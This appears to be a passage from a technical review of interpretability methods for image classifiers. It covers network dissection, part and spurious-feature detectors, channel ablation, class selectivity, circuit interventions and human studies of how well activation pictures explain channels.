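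One channel became an airplane detector, although the network had been trained only on scene labels such as "hangar" and "runway". Its IoU with airplanes was 9.0%. When Bau and colleagues applied a simple threshold to the channel's strongest response on ImageNet images, it distinguished the two airplane classes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. This is another example of a useful detector with a modest IoU. An IoU of 9.0% is also not unusually low, since the Network Dissection project page shows 20.5% for the best dog detector and 7.0% for the best house detector in a VGG16 of this kind.

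The segmentation model allowed tests on many more images than people could label, but it makes mistakes. If it confuses robot arms with cranes, a channel that detects robot arms gets the wrong name or no name.

### Looking for 105 labelled parts

Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, started from a list of object parts and asked how many have a detector in the network. They used 105 parts of 16 kinds of object from PASCAL-Part, a dataset that outlines parts of animals, vehicles and household objects. Their main network was an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and then adapted to find objects in photographs.

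They made the test as easy as they could. They showed the network only the area around the object, using images it had seen in training. They treated every peak in a feature map as a detection, and counted it as correct if its box and the part's box had an IoU of at least 0.4. Because the receptive field is square and usually much larger than the part, they trained a small model for each channel and part to move and resize the box. The best channel for each part had a mean average precision of 6.1 out of 100 without this correction and 19.0 with it. The channels had been responding at consistent positions relative to the parts, but the uncorrected boxes were too large to show it.

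Searching for the best combination of channels for each part raised the mean to 24.2. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted a part as having emerged if its combination scored above 30, and 34 of the 105 parts did. For 71 parts, some combination found more than half the examples, but for about 37 of these, that combination also fired in too many other places.

Larger parts tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.7 between a part's relative size and its score. A horse's torso scored 72.3, but its ear scored only 6.6 and a cat's eye 5.6. Bicycle wheels and people's heads were easy to detect despite being small. These parts are especially useful for recognising the object. Across all parts, the score had a correlation of 0.65 with how much the network's confidence fell when the researchers blacked the part out.

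The researchers then measured what share of channels respond to any part at all. For each of the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer and each of the 16 objects, an annotator looked at the ten strongest responses and judged whether at least seven showed the same thing. On average, 7% of the channels responded to a part of the object, 3% to background such as grass or road, and 10% to something else, often a colour, a texture or a piece of a part. Most of the rest had no identifiable theme.

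By these judgements, 59 of the labelled parts had a detector, compared with 34 by average precision. Ten strong responses from a channel can all fall on wheels even if its weaker responses are scattered across the image. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest this is one reason earlier researchers, including Zeiler and Fergus, saw part detectors so readily. Conclusions drawn from a handful of mosaics need the same caution.

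However, one of their results favours class-specific pictures. For any one object, only about nine of the 256 channels clearly changed the score when switched off. Of these, 40% responded to parts and 4% to background, while another 30% responded mostly to pieces or groups of parts. If a class mask selects the channels that matter for goldfish, its picture should contain more parts than a picture of the whole layer. This result does not show whether NAD selects those channels.

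### What to expect for Goldfish and AutoFactory

Networks trained on scenes do better on one measure and worse on another. The object counts in this table come from *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* by Zhou, Bau and Torralba, and the part scores come from Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues.

| Measure, last convolutional layer | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on Places |
|---|---:|---:|
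| AlexNet, channels that detect objects | 49 | 81 |
| AlexNet, distinct objects | 21 | 40 |
| ResNet, channels that detect objects | 858 | 774 |
| ResNet, distinct objects | 75 | 84 |
| AlexNet, mean average precision for parts | 23.2 | 18.1 |

The results are compatible because objects and parts are different targets. Classifying scenes requires recognising objects such as beds and cars, but depends less on telling a car's door from its wheel. In the ImageNet networks, the most common object detectors were for dogs, which have many ImageNet classes.

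For AutoFactory, highlights in the upper layers of VGG16 are therefore more likely to mark whole objects, such as cars or machines, than the parts of those objects. It is reasonable to call them "parts" if that means parts of the scene. But Bau and colleagues' list for this network also includes materials and colours, so a highlight on a steel roof may come from a channel that responds to metal in any building.

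For Goldfish, a part detector is more plausible, though not for every part. The results for cats and horses suggest that a highlight is more likely to reflect the head or body than the eye, unless the eye is unusually useful for recognising the fish. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also tested a VGG16 trained only on ImageNet, as in the Goldfish case. Its mean part score rose from 12.4 after the third block of layers to 19.6 after the fourth and 22.1 after the fifth, so any pictures in the Goldfish series that show parts should be from the upper layers. None of the 16 objects tested was a fish, so these conclusions are inferred from other animals and vehicles.

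### Channels that respond to surroundings

Godi, Carletti and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Deep Architectures by Visual Summaries*, looked for important regions without examining channels. In each photograph, they searched for a small region that sharply lowered the correct class's score when blurred. They then grouped similar regions across photographs of the same class and asked people to name each group. For "robin", the groups were the head, body, legs, wings and tail. For "cowboy hat", they were the ear, face and chin, none of which is part of a hat. One of the groups for "bullet train" was the rails. The study covered only 18 ImageNet classes, but it shows that, in the same kind of network, the decisive regions are parts of the object for some classes and things that usually appear next to it for others.

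In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) ran a much larger survey in which people judged channels from activation pictures. They call a feature "core" if it is always part of the object and "spurious" if it only tends to appear with it, as fingers do with the class "band aid". They used a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small input changes designed to cause errors, because the channels of such networks are easier to interpret. For each class, they multiplied every channel's mean response by its weight in the class score and kept the five channels, out of 2,048, with the highest results.

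Five workers judged each channel. They saw the five images with the strongest responses, activation pictures for those images, and versions of the images altered to make the channel respond more strongly. They then decided whether the channel focused on the main object, a separate object or the background, and the majority answer became the label. The altered images were sometimes essential. In one case, the activation picture covered both a cougar and some wires, and only the altered image showed that the channel responded to the wires. A reader with only the activation picture would probably have thought the channel responded to the cougar.

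In the first 232 classes, workers judged 160 of 1,160 class-channel pairs to be spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious channel. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the survey to all 1,000 classes, with five channels per class. Workers judged 4,370 of the 5,000 pairs to be core and 630 (12.6%) to be spurious. At least one channel was spurious in 357 classes, and all five were spurious in 15 of those.

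Five images are not many to base a label on, so the researchers had workers check whether the same feature appeared in more images of the class. It did for 96.5% of the core channels and 86.8% of the spurious ones.

The University of Maryland's *Salient Imagenet Dataset* offers masks for five channels for each of the 1,000 classes, including goldfish. Based on the overall figures, a class has about a 36% chance that at least one of its five most important channels responds to something other than the object. There is no obvious reason to assume a lower risk for goldfish, which are usually photographed in tanks. A "core" label would also not show whether a channel responds to a part, because channels that respond to the whole fish, its orange scales or its fins would all receive that label.

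Singla and Feizi also used the masks to test ordinary networks, adding noise to either the core or the spurious regions. For "drake", noise on any of the spurious regions lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise on any of the core regions lowered it by less than 5%. Across classes, however, four standard networks lost about the same amount of accuracy from either kind of noise. Singla and Feizi conclude that these networks do not distinguish much between an object and its surroundings. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus (2023) mentions the similar drops as a shortcoming of this line of work. Coarse masks could contribute to the similarity, since a mask from a 7 by 7 grid meant to cover the water will often cover some of the fish.

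Networks rely on an object's surroundings much more for some classes than for others. *Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi) collected outlines for 15 classes where this reliance is especially strong, and found that the objects in them tend to be smaller and further from the centre of the photograph. A network should therefore be less likely to rely on the surroundings in a typical close-up of a goldfish than in a distant view.

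### Small patches, texture and shape

Even a highlight that falls on a fin may not come from a fin detector. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network on Places, 117 of the 256 channels in its last layer changed label. Among those 117, the old and new concepts had a similar shape in 47 cases, a similar texture in 31 and a similar colour in 18, but were similar types of object in only 13. One channel changed from white dogs to waterfalls, so its "dog" label may have depended largely on a white, streaky surface that also occurs elsewhere.

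BagNets, which Brendel and Bethge introduced in 2019, show how accurately a network can classify photographs from such local patterns alone. Brendel and Bethge changed a ResNet-50 so that each cell of its last feature maps could draw on only a small square of the photograph. They then averaged the class evidence from all the squares, so the network could not use the arrangement of the parts. With squares of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct ImageNet class was among its first five guesses for 87.6% of the photographs. BagNets also avoid the usual uncertainty about which part of the photograph produced a value, because nothing outside a square can affect its value. Brendel and Bethge found that one of these networks recognised the tench, a freshwater fish, partly by fingers against a greenish background, since anglers often pose with their catch. Their results show that local evidence is enough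 for high accuracy, but not that VGG16 or ResNet50 uses it in the same way.

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues tested networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. When a standard ResNet-50 chose one of the two classes, it followed the shape in about 22% of cases, compared with about 96% for people. Many researchers concluded that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture. In 2025, Burgert and colleagues questioned this conclusion because the test forces a choice between two conflicting cues. They instead suppressed shape, texture or colour one at a time, and found that such networks depend mainly on local shape, though newer designs and training methods reduce this dependence. Local shape is closer to what people mean by a part, but it includes the curve of a leaf as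 well as the curve of a fin.

Better part labels would help settle the question for particular classes. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) presents RIVAL10, which outlines whole objects and 18 attributes in about 26,000 ImageNet pictures, but its ten classes do not include a fish. PartImageNet (2021) outlines the parts of 158 ImageNet classes, dividing fish into head, body, fins and tail. With those outlines, a researcher could compute the IoU between each channel in a goldfish mask and each part, then use fish of other colours to separate fin detectors from colour detectors.

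## Testing whether the highlighted channels decide the class

An activation picture supports the claim that a channel is active on goldfish photographs, but not the claim that the network uses this activity to classify them as goldfish. Even if labelled outlines confirmed that the channel responds to the fins, the network might still recognise the class by other means.

A made-up network whose last layer has three channels shows the difference. Each class score is again a weighted sum of the averaged feature maps. The rival class is another fish, the tench.

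| Channel | Responds to | Average on a goldfish photograph | Weight for "goldfish" | Weight for "tench" |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | Rippled water | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Fins | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | Scales | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The scores are 7 for "goldfish" and 4 for "tench". Channel A is five times as active as channel B and would dominate an image made by summing the channels, yet removing it changes neither score. Removing channel B lowers the scores to 1 for "goldfish" and 2 for "tench", so the network predicts "tench". A channel can also raise a class's score without affecting the prediction. If channel A had a weight of 0.5 for every class, it would raise every score by 5 and leave the probabilities unchanged.

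### Switching channels off

Ablation tests whether a network uses a channel. A researcher measures the intact network's accuracy on held-out photographs, then overwrites one channel's feature map with a fixed value at every position and in every photograph. The researcher runs the later layers as usual and measures accuracy again, without retraining the network, because retraining would let other channels compensate. The researcher can also remove a set of channels to test whether they are necessary, or remove all the others to test whether the set is sufficient.

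The fixed value is usually zero or the channel's average, and the choice can change the result. Suppose a channel always has a value between 4 and 6, with an average of 5, and a weight of 2 for "goldfish". Replacing its value with zero lowers the goldfish score by about 10 points, but replacing it with 5 changes the score by at most 2, so the channel looks important only when the replacement is zero. The average is better here because the channel is never zero. If a channel is zero on 99 photographs and 50 on the hundredth, its average is 0.5, and using that as the replacement adds a weak false signal to the 99.

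Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared replacing channel activations with zeros and with averages in networks trained on CIFAR-10. Averages damaged performance significantly more, so the researchers used zeros in their other experiments. Zeros may have done less damage because many channels in such networks are inactive on most images.

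*FlyHack* (2026) reports a more extreme disagreement in a visual model wired according to a connectome, a map of the nerve connections in a brain. It searched for a small set of connections that could reproduce the model's behaviour on at least six of eight test clips after all the others were replaced. With zeros as replacements, the step-by-step search found no such set of up to 60 connections in any of ten models. With averages taken from the same stimulus, it succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. But only three of those 16 sets contained a path from the model's light receptors to its output. The averages themselves carried information about the stimulus, so the small sets did not explain the behaviour.

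Redundancy can also mislead. If two channels both detect wheels and either is enough to recognise a car, removing one changes nothing, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use wheels. Cui, Wang and Wang (2019), in *CHIP*, therefore switch off many random subsets of a layer's channels and estimate every channel's importance from the combined results. For class $c$, they choose the importance values $w_c$ that minimise

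$$
\frac12\sum_n h(d_n)\sum_s f^c(X_s)\big[w_c z_{s,n}-g^c(X_s,d_n)\big]^2+\lambda\lVert w_c\rVert_1 .
$$

Here $d_n$ is a pattern of channels switched on and off, $z_{s,n}$ contains the feature-map averages for photograph $X_s$ under that pattern, and $g^c$ is the altered network's prediction for the class. The factor $h$ gives more weight to patterns close to the intact network, and $f^c$ to photographs that the intact network assigns to the class. The last term pushes the values of unimportant channels to zero. Some patterns switch off both wheel detectors, so the fit can detect a contribution that single removals miss. However, a weighted sum cannot represent that either detector alone is enough, so it can only divide the importance between them.

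### Removing the channels that matter for one class

The simplest way to test whether a network uses its most active channels is to remove them. Kuwajima and colleagues did this in the last convolutional layer of CaffeNet, setting to zero the channels that the counting rule identified as most frequently active for a class. The class lost accuracy faster than when they removed random channels. They published the result as two curves for one sample class and took it as support for their assumption that highly active channels contribute to the answer.

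The comparison with random channels is weak, though, because many of them were probably close to zero on photographs of that class, so setting them to zero would have little effect. A stricter control would remove channels that are as active on the class as the highlighted ones, but no more active there than on other classes. The curves also cover only the sample class, so they don't show whether the removed channels mattered especially for that class or for many classes.

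Bau and colleagues provide much stronger evidence from a VGG16 trained on Places365. They removed each of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer in turn and ranked them by how much each removal reduced accuracy for a given class. They ranked the channels using training images, then measured the effect of removing groups of channels on held-out images. For each class, the network had to distinguish its photographs from those of all other scenes, with both sides weighted equally, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows the results for "ski resort".

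| Channels in the last convolutional layer | "Ski resort" against other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---:|---:|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| Without the 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| Without the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing 20 channels almost eliminated the network's ability to recognise ski resorts and hardly affected the other classes. Those 20 channels alone were also nearly enough to recognise ski resorts. Across all 365 classes, removing a class's 20 most important channels reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by an average of 3.6 percentage points.

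This test avoids the main weakness of NAD's accuracy test, which used only photographs of the chosen class. A set of channels that always produced "ski resort" would score 50% here, well below the 77.7% that the 20 channels reached. The AutoFactory pictures were made with a similar VGG16, so a small set of channels very likely determines whether that network recognises a car factory. This doesn't show that NAD's mask for that class contains those channels, but a researcher could check by comparing the two lists.

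Bau and colleagues also found that the channels best matching human concepts tended to be important for many classes. Channels that mattered for only one class, or for none, were harder to interpret. A method that looks for channels exclusive to one class may therefore miss some of the clearest detectors of parts and objects, such as a snow detector that helps recognise both ski resorts and glaciers.

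### The dispute over class-selective channels

Researchers have disagreed about whether channels that respond mainly to one class are especially important. Morcos and colleagues measured this preference with a selectivity index. Let $\mu_{\max}$ be the channel's average activity on its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ its average on all the others. Then

$$
\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}} .
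$$

The index is 0 if a channel's average activation is the same for every class, and 1 if the channel responds to only one class. A channel that averages 6 on goldfish and 2 on everything else scores 0.5.

Morcos and colleagues then removed units one by one and measured how much the network's overall error on test data rose. In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity and damage were almost unrelated (rank correlation 0.095). In a network trained on CIFAR-10, removing more selective channels tended to do less damage (correlation −0.428), and most of this relation came from the early layers. In a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective channels was no more harmful than removing unselective ones. They warned that explaining networks through their most selective units could be misleading.

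They measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as fins, and noted that their results might not carry over to features. With 1,000 classes, the index also barely separates channels that detect a feature from channels that detect a single class. A fin detector with an average activation of 6 on each of ten kinds of fish and 0 on all other classes would score 0.98, almost the same as a channel that responds only to goldfish.

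Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that measuring only overall accuracy misses most of the damage. When they removed a channel that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained on Places, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for "youth hostel" and 15 for "bedroom". Removing a waterfall detector lowered accuracy for "waterfall" by 50 points. The two sets of results are compatible, because a loss of 23 points in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

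For more than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer, removing that channel alone lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class. The largest of 365 differences will often be sizeable by chance, so this figure needs a control. Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activity into random mixtures of channels, removed one mixture at a time and then reversed the rotation. The largest class drops were smaller for the mixtures than for single channels, which means that the channels specialise. The researchers also removed channels in groups, choosing at each step the one whose removal most reduced accuracy for the target class. Removing five channels this way lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by over 40. Removing random groups of the same size had a negligible effect.

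Zhou and colleagues confirmed the earlier finding that ablating more selective channels reduces overall accuracy less. But the more selective a channel was, the more its ablation reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class. They also trained a simple classifier to predict which class a channel mattered for most, using only how well the channel matched various human concepts. It was right for 38.7% of the channels in networks it had not seen during training. This is far above chance with 365 possible classes, so knowing what a channel responds to helps predict its use. But the classifier was wrong for most channels, so a label such as "fin detector" cannot replace ablation.

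Other removal studies found mixed results. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some units matter for most classes, some only for particular classes and some for none. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes experiments that removed several units together, and the results suggest that selectivity is mildly beneficial.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, pointed out that ablation cannot settle whether a network needs selective channels in the first place. It only shows what happens when a channel is missing from a network whose training relied on having it. They therefore changed the training. To the usual loss, they added a term for the mean selectivity $\mu_{SI}$ of all channels:

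$$
L=-\sum_c y_c\log\hat y_c-\alpha\,\mu_{SI}.
$$

A negative $\alpha$ discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it. The table shows results for an 18-layer ResNet trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with 20 training runs per setting.

| Setting | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| $\alpha=0$ (normal training) | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| $\alpha=-1$ | 0.22 | 53.60% |
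| $\alpha=-3$ | 0.12 | About the same as normal training |

Further reductions in selectivity lowered accuracy. Encouraging selectivity also reduced it at every strength tested, to about 25% at $\alpha=5$. Liang and colleagues likewise found that class-specific filters lowered accuracy on ImageNet. In a VGG16-like network trained on CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos cut selectivity by a factor of five and lost only half a percentage point of accuracy.

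A network might avoid the penalty by spreading its preference for a class over several channels. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the combination of channels with the highest possible selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the training had reduced selectivity in general. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed, so combinations of channels there remained selective even when the individual channels were less so.

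These experiments show that a network can do without highly selective channels, but an ordinary VGG16 may still rely on the ones it has. Selectivity may also matter more at some stages of training than at others, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that it was important for learning in the first epochs. Class-by-class ablation is the more relevant test for the Goldfish and AutoFactory pictures because they come from ordinary trained networks.

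### Masks that activate silent channels

A mask switches off many channels at once, and this can change what the remaining channels do. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, examined methods that search for the smallest part of a network that gives the same output for one photograph. If $a$ stands for the activity of all neurons (their word for the elements that a mask keeps or drops), the aim is to find a mask $m$ of zeros and ones that minimises

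$$
\mathcal L\big(\Phi(x),\,\Phi(x;\,m\odot a)\big)\quad\text{with at most }\kappa\text{ neurons kept.}
$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the output of the intact network and $\Phi(x;m\odot a)$ is the output with the mask applied. This objective does not require the remaining neurons to have contributed to the original answer. Suppose a neuron computes $\max(0, 2P - 3Q)$, where $P$ and $Q$ are the values of two channels. If $P$ is 2 and $Q$ is 3, then $2P - 3Q$ is −5, so the neuron outputs 0. If the mask drops $Q$, the neuron outputs 4 and can help produce the right class, although it contributed nothing in the intact network.

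To show that this can happen on a large scale, Khakzar and colleagues designed an algorithm to find such solutions. At each step, it removed the active neuron with the least effect on the output and left the silent ones in place. They ran it on a VGG16 with 1,000 ImageNet images until only 10% of the neurons remained. About 69% of these had been silent in the intact network. They then tested the gates that Wang et al. learn for single images. When every gate started fully open, at 1, as in Wang et al., about 8% of the selected neurons had originally been silent. When the gates started at random values, the selection overlapped much less with the originally active neurons.

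As an alternative, Khakzar and colleagues select neurons by their estimated contribution to the output of the intact network:

$$
c_j=\left|a_j\,\frac{\partial\Phi(x)}{\partial a_j}\right| .
$$

A silent neuron has $a_j=0$, so it contributes nothing and cannot be selected by contribution. One check was to generate images that maximised the output using only the selected neurons. For a photograph of figs, the neurons selected by contribution produced recognisable figs. Those selected by pruning produced images that looked like noise, except when the pruning gates started at 1.

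This critique applies to NAD. Hu and colleagues start their masks from random values, which worked worse for the gates. Their pictures show feature maps computed inside the sub-architecture, so a highlight on a goldfish may come from a channel that is inactive on the same photograph in the whole network. The layer loss does not prevent this. If a channel is inactive on all training photographs of a class, $r$ is zero and both terms of the loss, $\beta(r\mu)^2$ and $\lVert r-\mu r\rVert^2$, are zero for any value of $\mu$. Unless the cross-entropy term changes it, the mask value stays at its random starting point, and about half of such channels would remain in the sub-architecture by chance.

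There are some good arguments in NAD's defence. The 69% comes from an algorithm designed to fail, and it applies to masks that keep only a tenth of the network. If NAD's masks overlap as random masks would, they keep well over half of the channels in most cases, which should distort the remaining activity less. NAD also learns each mask from all the training photographs of a class. A channel that is silent on one goldfish photograph may be active on others, and few channels will be silent on all of them. Finally, the reconstruction term penalises departures from each layer's original feature maps, whereas the pruning objective depends only on the output.

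This last answer is convincing for ResNet50 and DenseNet121, where the reconstruction term outweighs the penalty. It is weaker for VGG16, because the printed loss with $\beta=4.5$ favours dropping strongly active channels. The hit rates show that the remaining channels respond more to the right photograph in some layers, but this is not conclusive, because a channel that became active only because of the mask could do the same.

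Hu and colleagues do not report two measurements that would help test whether the highlighted channels decide the class. First, for each mask, a researcher could count how many of the remaining channels are silent on goldfish photographs in the intact network. Second, they could remove channels in the goldfish mask from the whole network and measure accuracy for every class. The mask contains so many channels that removing them all would probably destroy the network, so the test should remove only those that few other masks share. If these channels matter for goldfish, accuracy should fall much more for that class than for others, and more than after removing equally active channels outside the mask.

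### Testing circuits by intervention

Researchers also use interventions to test larger structures called circuits, sets of connected components that together do part of a network's work. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, build several circuits for one photograph, each for a different concept. They start from channels whose activity on the photograph ranks in the top 1% across all images. They then set a channel to zero and record which channels in the next layer weaken most. They keep a connection only if the two channels also share enough of the images that activate them most strongly. For a photograph of a scoreboard, the 17 circuits included one for the sky, one for flags and one for a clock.

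They then removed these circuits for 100 ImageNet photographs and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of other channels. The table gives the average score (the value before conversion to a probability).

| Network | Intact | Circuits removed | Random channels removed | Channels outside the circuits removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
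| ResNet101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
| VGG19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |

The channels in the circuits clearly matter more. However, the circuits start from exceptionally active channels, so this comparison has a similar weakness to the one by Kuwajima and colleagues. Kwon and colleagues offer more specific evidence from a single photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, which a ResNet50 had classified as a soccer ball. As predicted, switching off a circuit related to soccer balls raised the score for the correct breed, and so did doubling the activity of a circuit related to schipperkes.

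A similar test replaces one concept with another. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers suppressed features that represented Mars and activated features for Earth. The model's later features and final output changed to concepts related to Earth.

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, tested circuits for ImageNet classes in vision transformers. Their circuits consist of connections between components instead of the components themselves. For each class, they took 128 correctly classified photographs and a copy of each with the object painted out and the gap filled in to match the background. If a connection is outside the circuit, it carries the value from the altered copy, so the input to component $v$ is

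$$
\text{in}_v=\sum_u\big[i_{uv}\,r_u(x)+(1-i_{uv})\,r_u(\tilde x)\big].
$$

Here $r_u(x)$ is the output of an earlier component $u$ on the original photograph, $r_u(\tilde x)$ is its output on the altered copy, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 for connections in the circuit and 0 for the rest. The algorithm tests the connections one at a time and drops those that hardly affect the class score relative to other classes. Taking replacements from the altered copy avoids the choice between zero and an average, because every replacement is a value the network produces on a realistic image.

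In a standard vision transformer, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections had nearly perfect accuracy on the class. The best existing method needed about ten times as many connections for similar accuracy. Like Hu and colleagues, Żukowska and colleagues measured accuracy only on photographs of the class itself. But the connections outside the circuit carry signals from a realistic background without the object, so information about the object can reach the output only through the circuit.

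Suppressing activity in circuits can also correct errors. OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text, can misclassify a photograph if someone adds a misleading word to it. Large added words caused the intended error in 39.1% of cases. Suppressing the activity that the words produced in the relevant circuits reduced this to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 57.0% to 55.8%. Suppressing random circuits of the same size did not have this effect.

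Circuits found for the same class from different samples of photographs overlapped by only 60% to 80%. Żukowska and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, meaning that several overlapping circuits can perform the same function. If class masks vary as much, a single Goldfish series shows only one of several possible selections of channels.

The painted-out copies also limit what researchers can learn from these circuits. Because both versions of a photograph have the same background, connections that carry only background information have almost the same value in both, and the algorithm drops them. The circuit for a network that recognised goldfish partly by the tank would therefore still mainly represent the fish. To measure the network's reliance on the tank, a researcher would need copies with only the tank painted out.

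## What people can and cannot read from activation pictures

Someone has to look at a highlighted patch and name what it covers before it can support a claim about fins or wheels. Researchers can test this last step of the method by showing people a picture, asking them to predict something about the network, and counting the correct answers.

### Choosing which pictures to show

Hu and colleagues published ten mosaics, drawn from the 1,000 classes in ImageNet and the 365 in Places365. A few hand-picked pictures cannot show how often a pattern holds. If the highlight fell on a recognisable part in only one class in ten, ImageNet would still contain 100 such classes, more than enough to illustrate a paper. Random selection helps, but ten classes are too few. Even if all ten showed the pattern, the true share could be as low as 74%, because $0.74^{10}$ is about 5%. A random sample of 100 classes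 gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and 400 classes give about five.

A fair sample would therefore contain at least 100 random classes and several random validation photographs of each, including photographs that the network misclassifies. The researcher would choose the layers before seeing any pictures. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) provide a model for this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, where they first drew a layer at random and then a channel within it. Later layers would have dominated a draw from all channels at once, because convolutional networks have more channels there.

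Researchers also have to set the scoring rule before they look at the pictures. For example, a highlight could count as "part" if at least half of its pixels fall inside the outline of one labelled part, as "object" if at least half fall on the object but no single part contains half, and as "surroundings" otherwise. The result then has to be compared with chance, because the body fills most of a goldfish and most highlights placed at random on the fish would land there. Places365 has no outlines, so for AutoFactory several people could independently name what is highlighted. They should not know whether a picture comes from the class mask, a random mask or an untrained network.

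Another approach is to summarise a large random sample in one display. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) took one million random ImageNet training images and recorded the activity of all channels at one random position in each. It then arranged the results by similarity and drew one synthetic image for each group. The article describes some of its close-ups as cherry-picked, but readers can check them against the full atlas.

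### Channels with more than one meaning

Even a fair sample of goldfish pictures cannot show what a channel does on other classes. *Feature Visualization* (2017) documents a channel in GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014, that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. In a picture of a cat, this channel would highlight the face, and a viewer would reasonably call it a face detector because nothing in the picture would suggest that it also responds to cars.

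Mosaics don't help much. If ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes show cars, a mosaic of a cat and three other randomly chosen classes includes a car about 3% of the time. Someone who looked at ten such mosaics would have a 26% chance of seeing at least one car.

Some cases are probably harder to notice. The same article describes a channel whose synthetic image looks like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. More varied synthetic images and real photographs indicated that the channel responds mainly to the texture of fur, and one photograph showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture. A class mask for goldfish could likewise keep a channel that responds to fins and to something unrelated. To find out, a researcher would have to look at the channel's moderate and strong responses across all classes.

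### Predicting which image a channel prefers

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people can predict a channel's response. In each trial, participants first saw reference images for one GoogLeNet channel. Depending on the trial, these were photographs or synthetic images, which a program makes by starting from random noise and changing the pixels until the channel responds as strongly as possible. Participants then saw two new photographs, one that activated the channel strongly and one that activated it very weakly. They had to pick the strongly activating one, which guessing would get right 50% of the time.

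| Reference images | Participants | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, first experiment | 10 | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, second experiment | 23 | 72% | 91% |
| One strongest only, second experiment | 23 | 64% | 73% |

Without reference images, participants scored close to 50%. Photographs also led to faster and more confident answers, and experts did no better than laypeople. The last row suggests that judging a channel from a single picture can be misleading.

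In the experiment, people scored about as well on randomly chosen channels as on channels picked for their clarity, and the small difference was not significant. Published examples may therefore be fairly typical in how readable they are, even if they were chosen for clarity. But this result doesn't show how often channels respond to object parts, since a readable channel may respond to stripes or sky instead.

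Borowski and colleagues designed the task to be as easy as possible, but participants can solve it partly by ruling out the image that resembles the weakest reference images. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated a version of the task but replaced the strongest references with images from the middle of the channel's range, which carry almost no information about the channel. Scores should have dropped to 50%, but participants scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer because they could still rule out images this way. Someone who looks at a Goldfish picture cannot do this, because they have no weakest images to compare it with.

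### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) used a second task that is closer to the question about object parts. People had to predict how covering part of a photograph would affect a channel's activation. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. In one copy the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the channel more strongly.

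The study split 323 crowd workers into five groups. One saw synthetic reference images, one saw photographs, one saw a mixture of the two, and one saw no references. The fifth saw photographs blurred everywhere except the patch most important to the channel's response. These blurred photographs come closest to an activation picture, and are arguably better, because the researchers chose the patch by its effect on the response.

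Without reference images, participants were right 60% of the time. Each of the four kinds of reference image raised this to only 66–67%, and the sharp patch gave no clear advantage over ordinary photographs. Two of the researchers, who knew the task well, did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the crowd workers.

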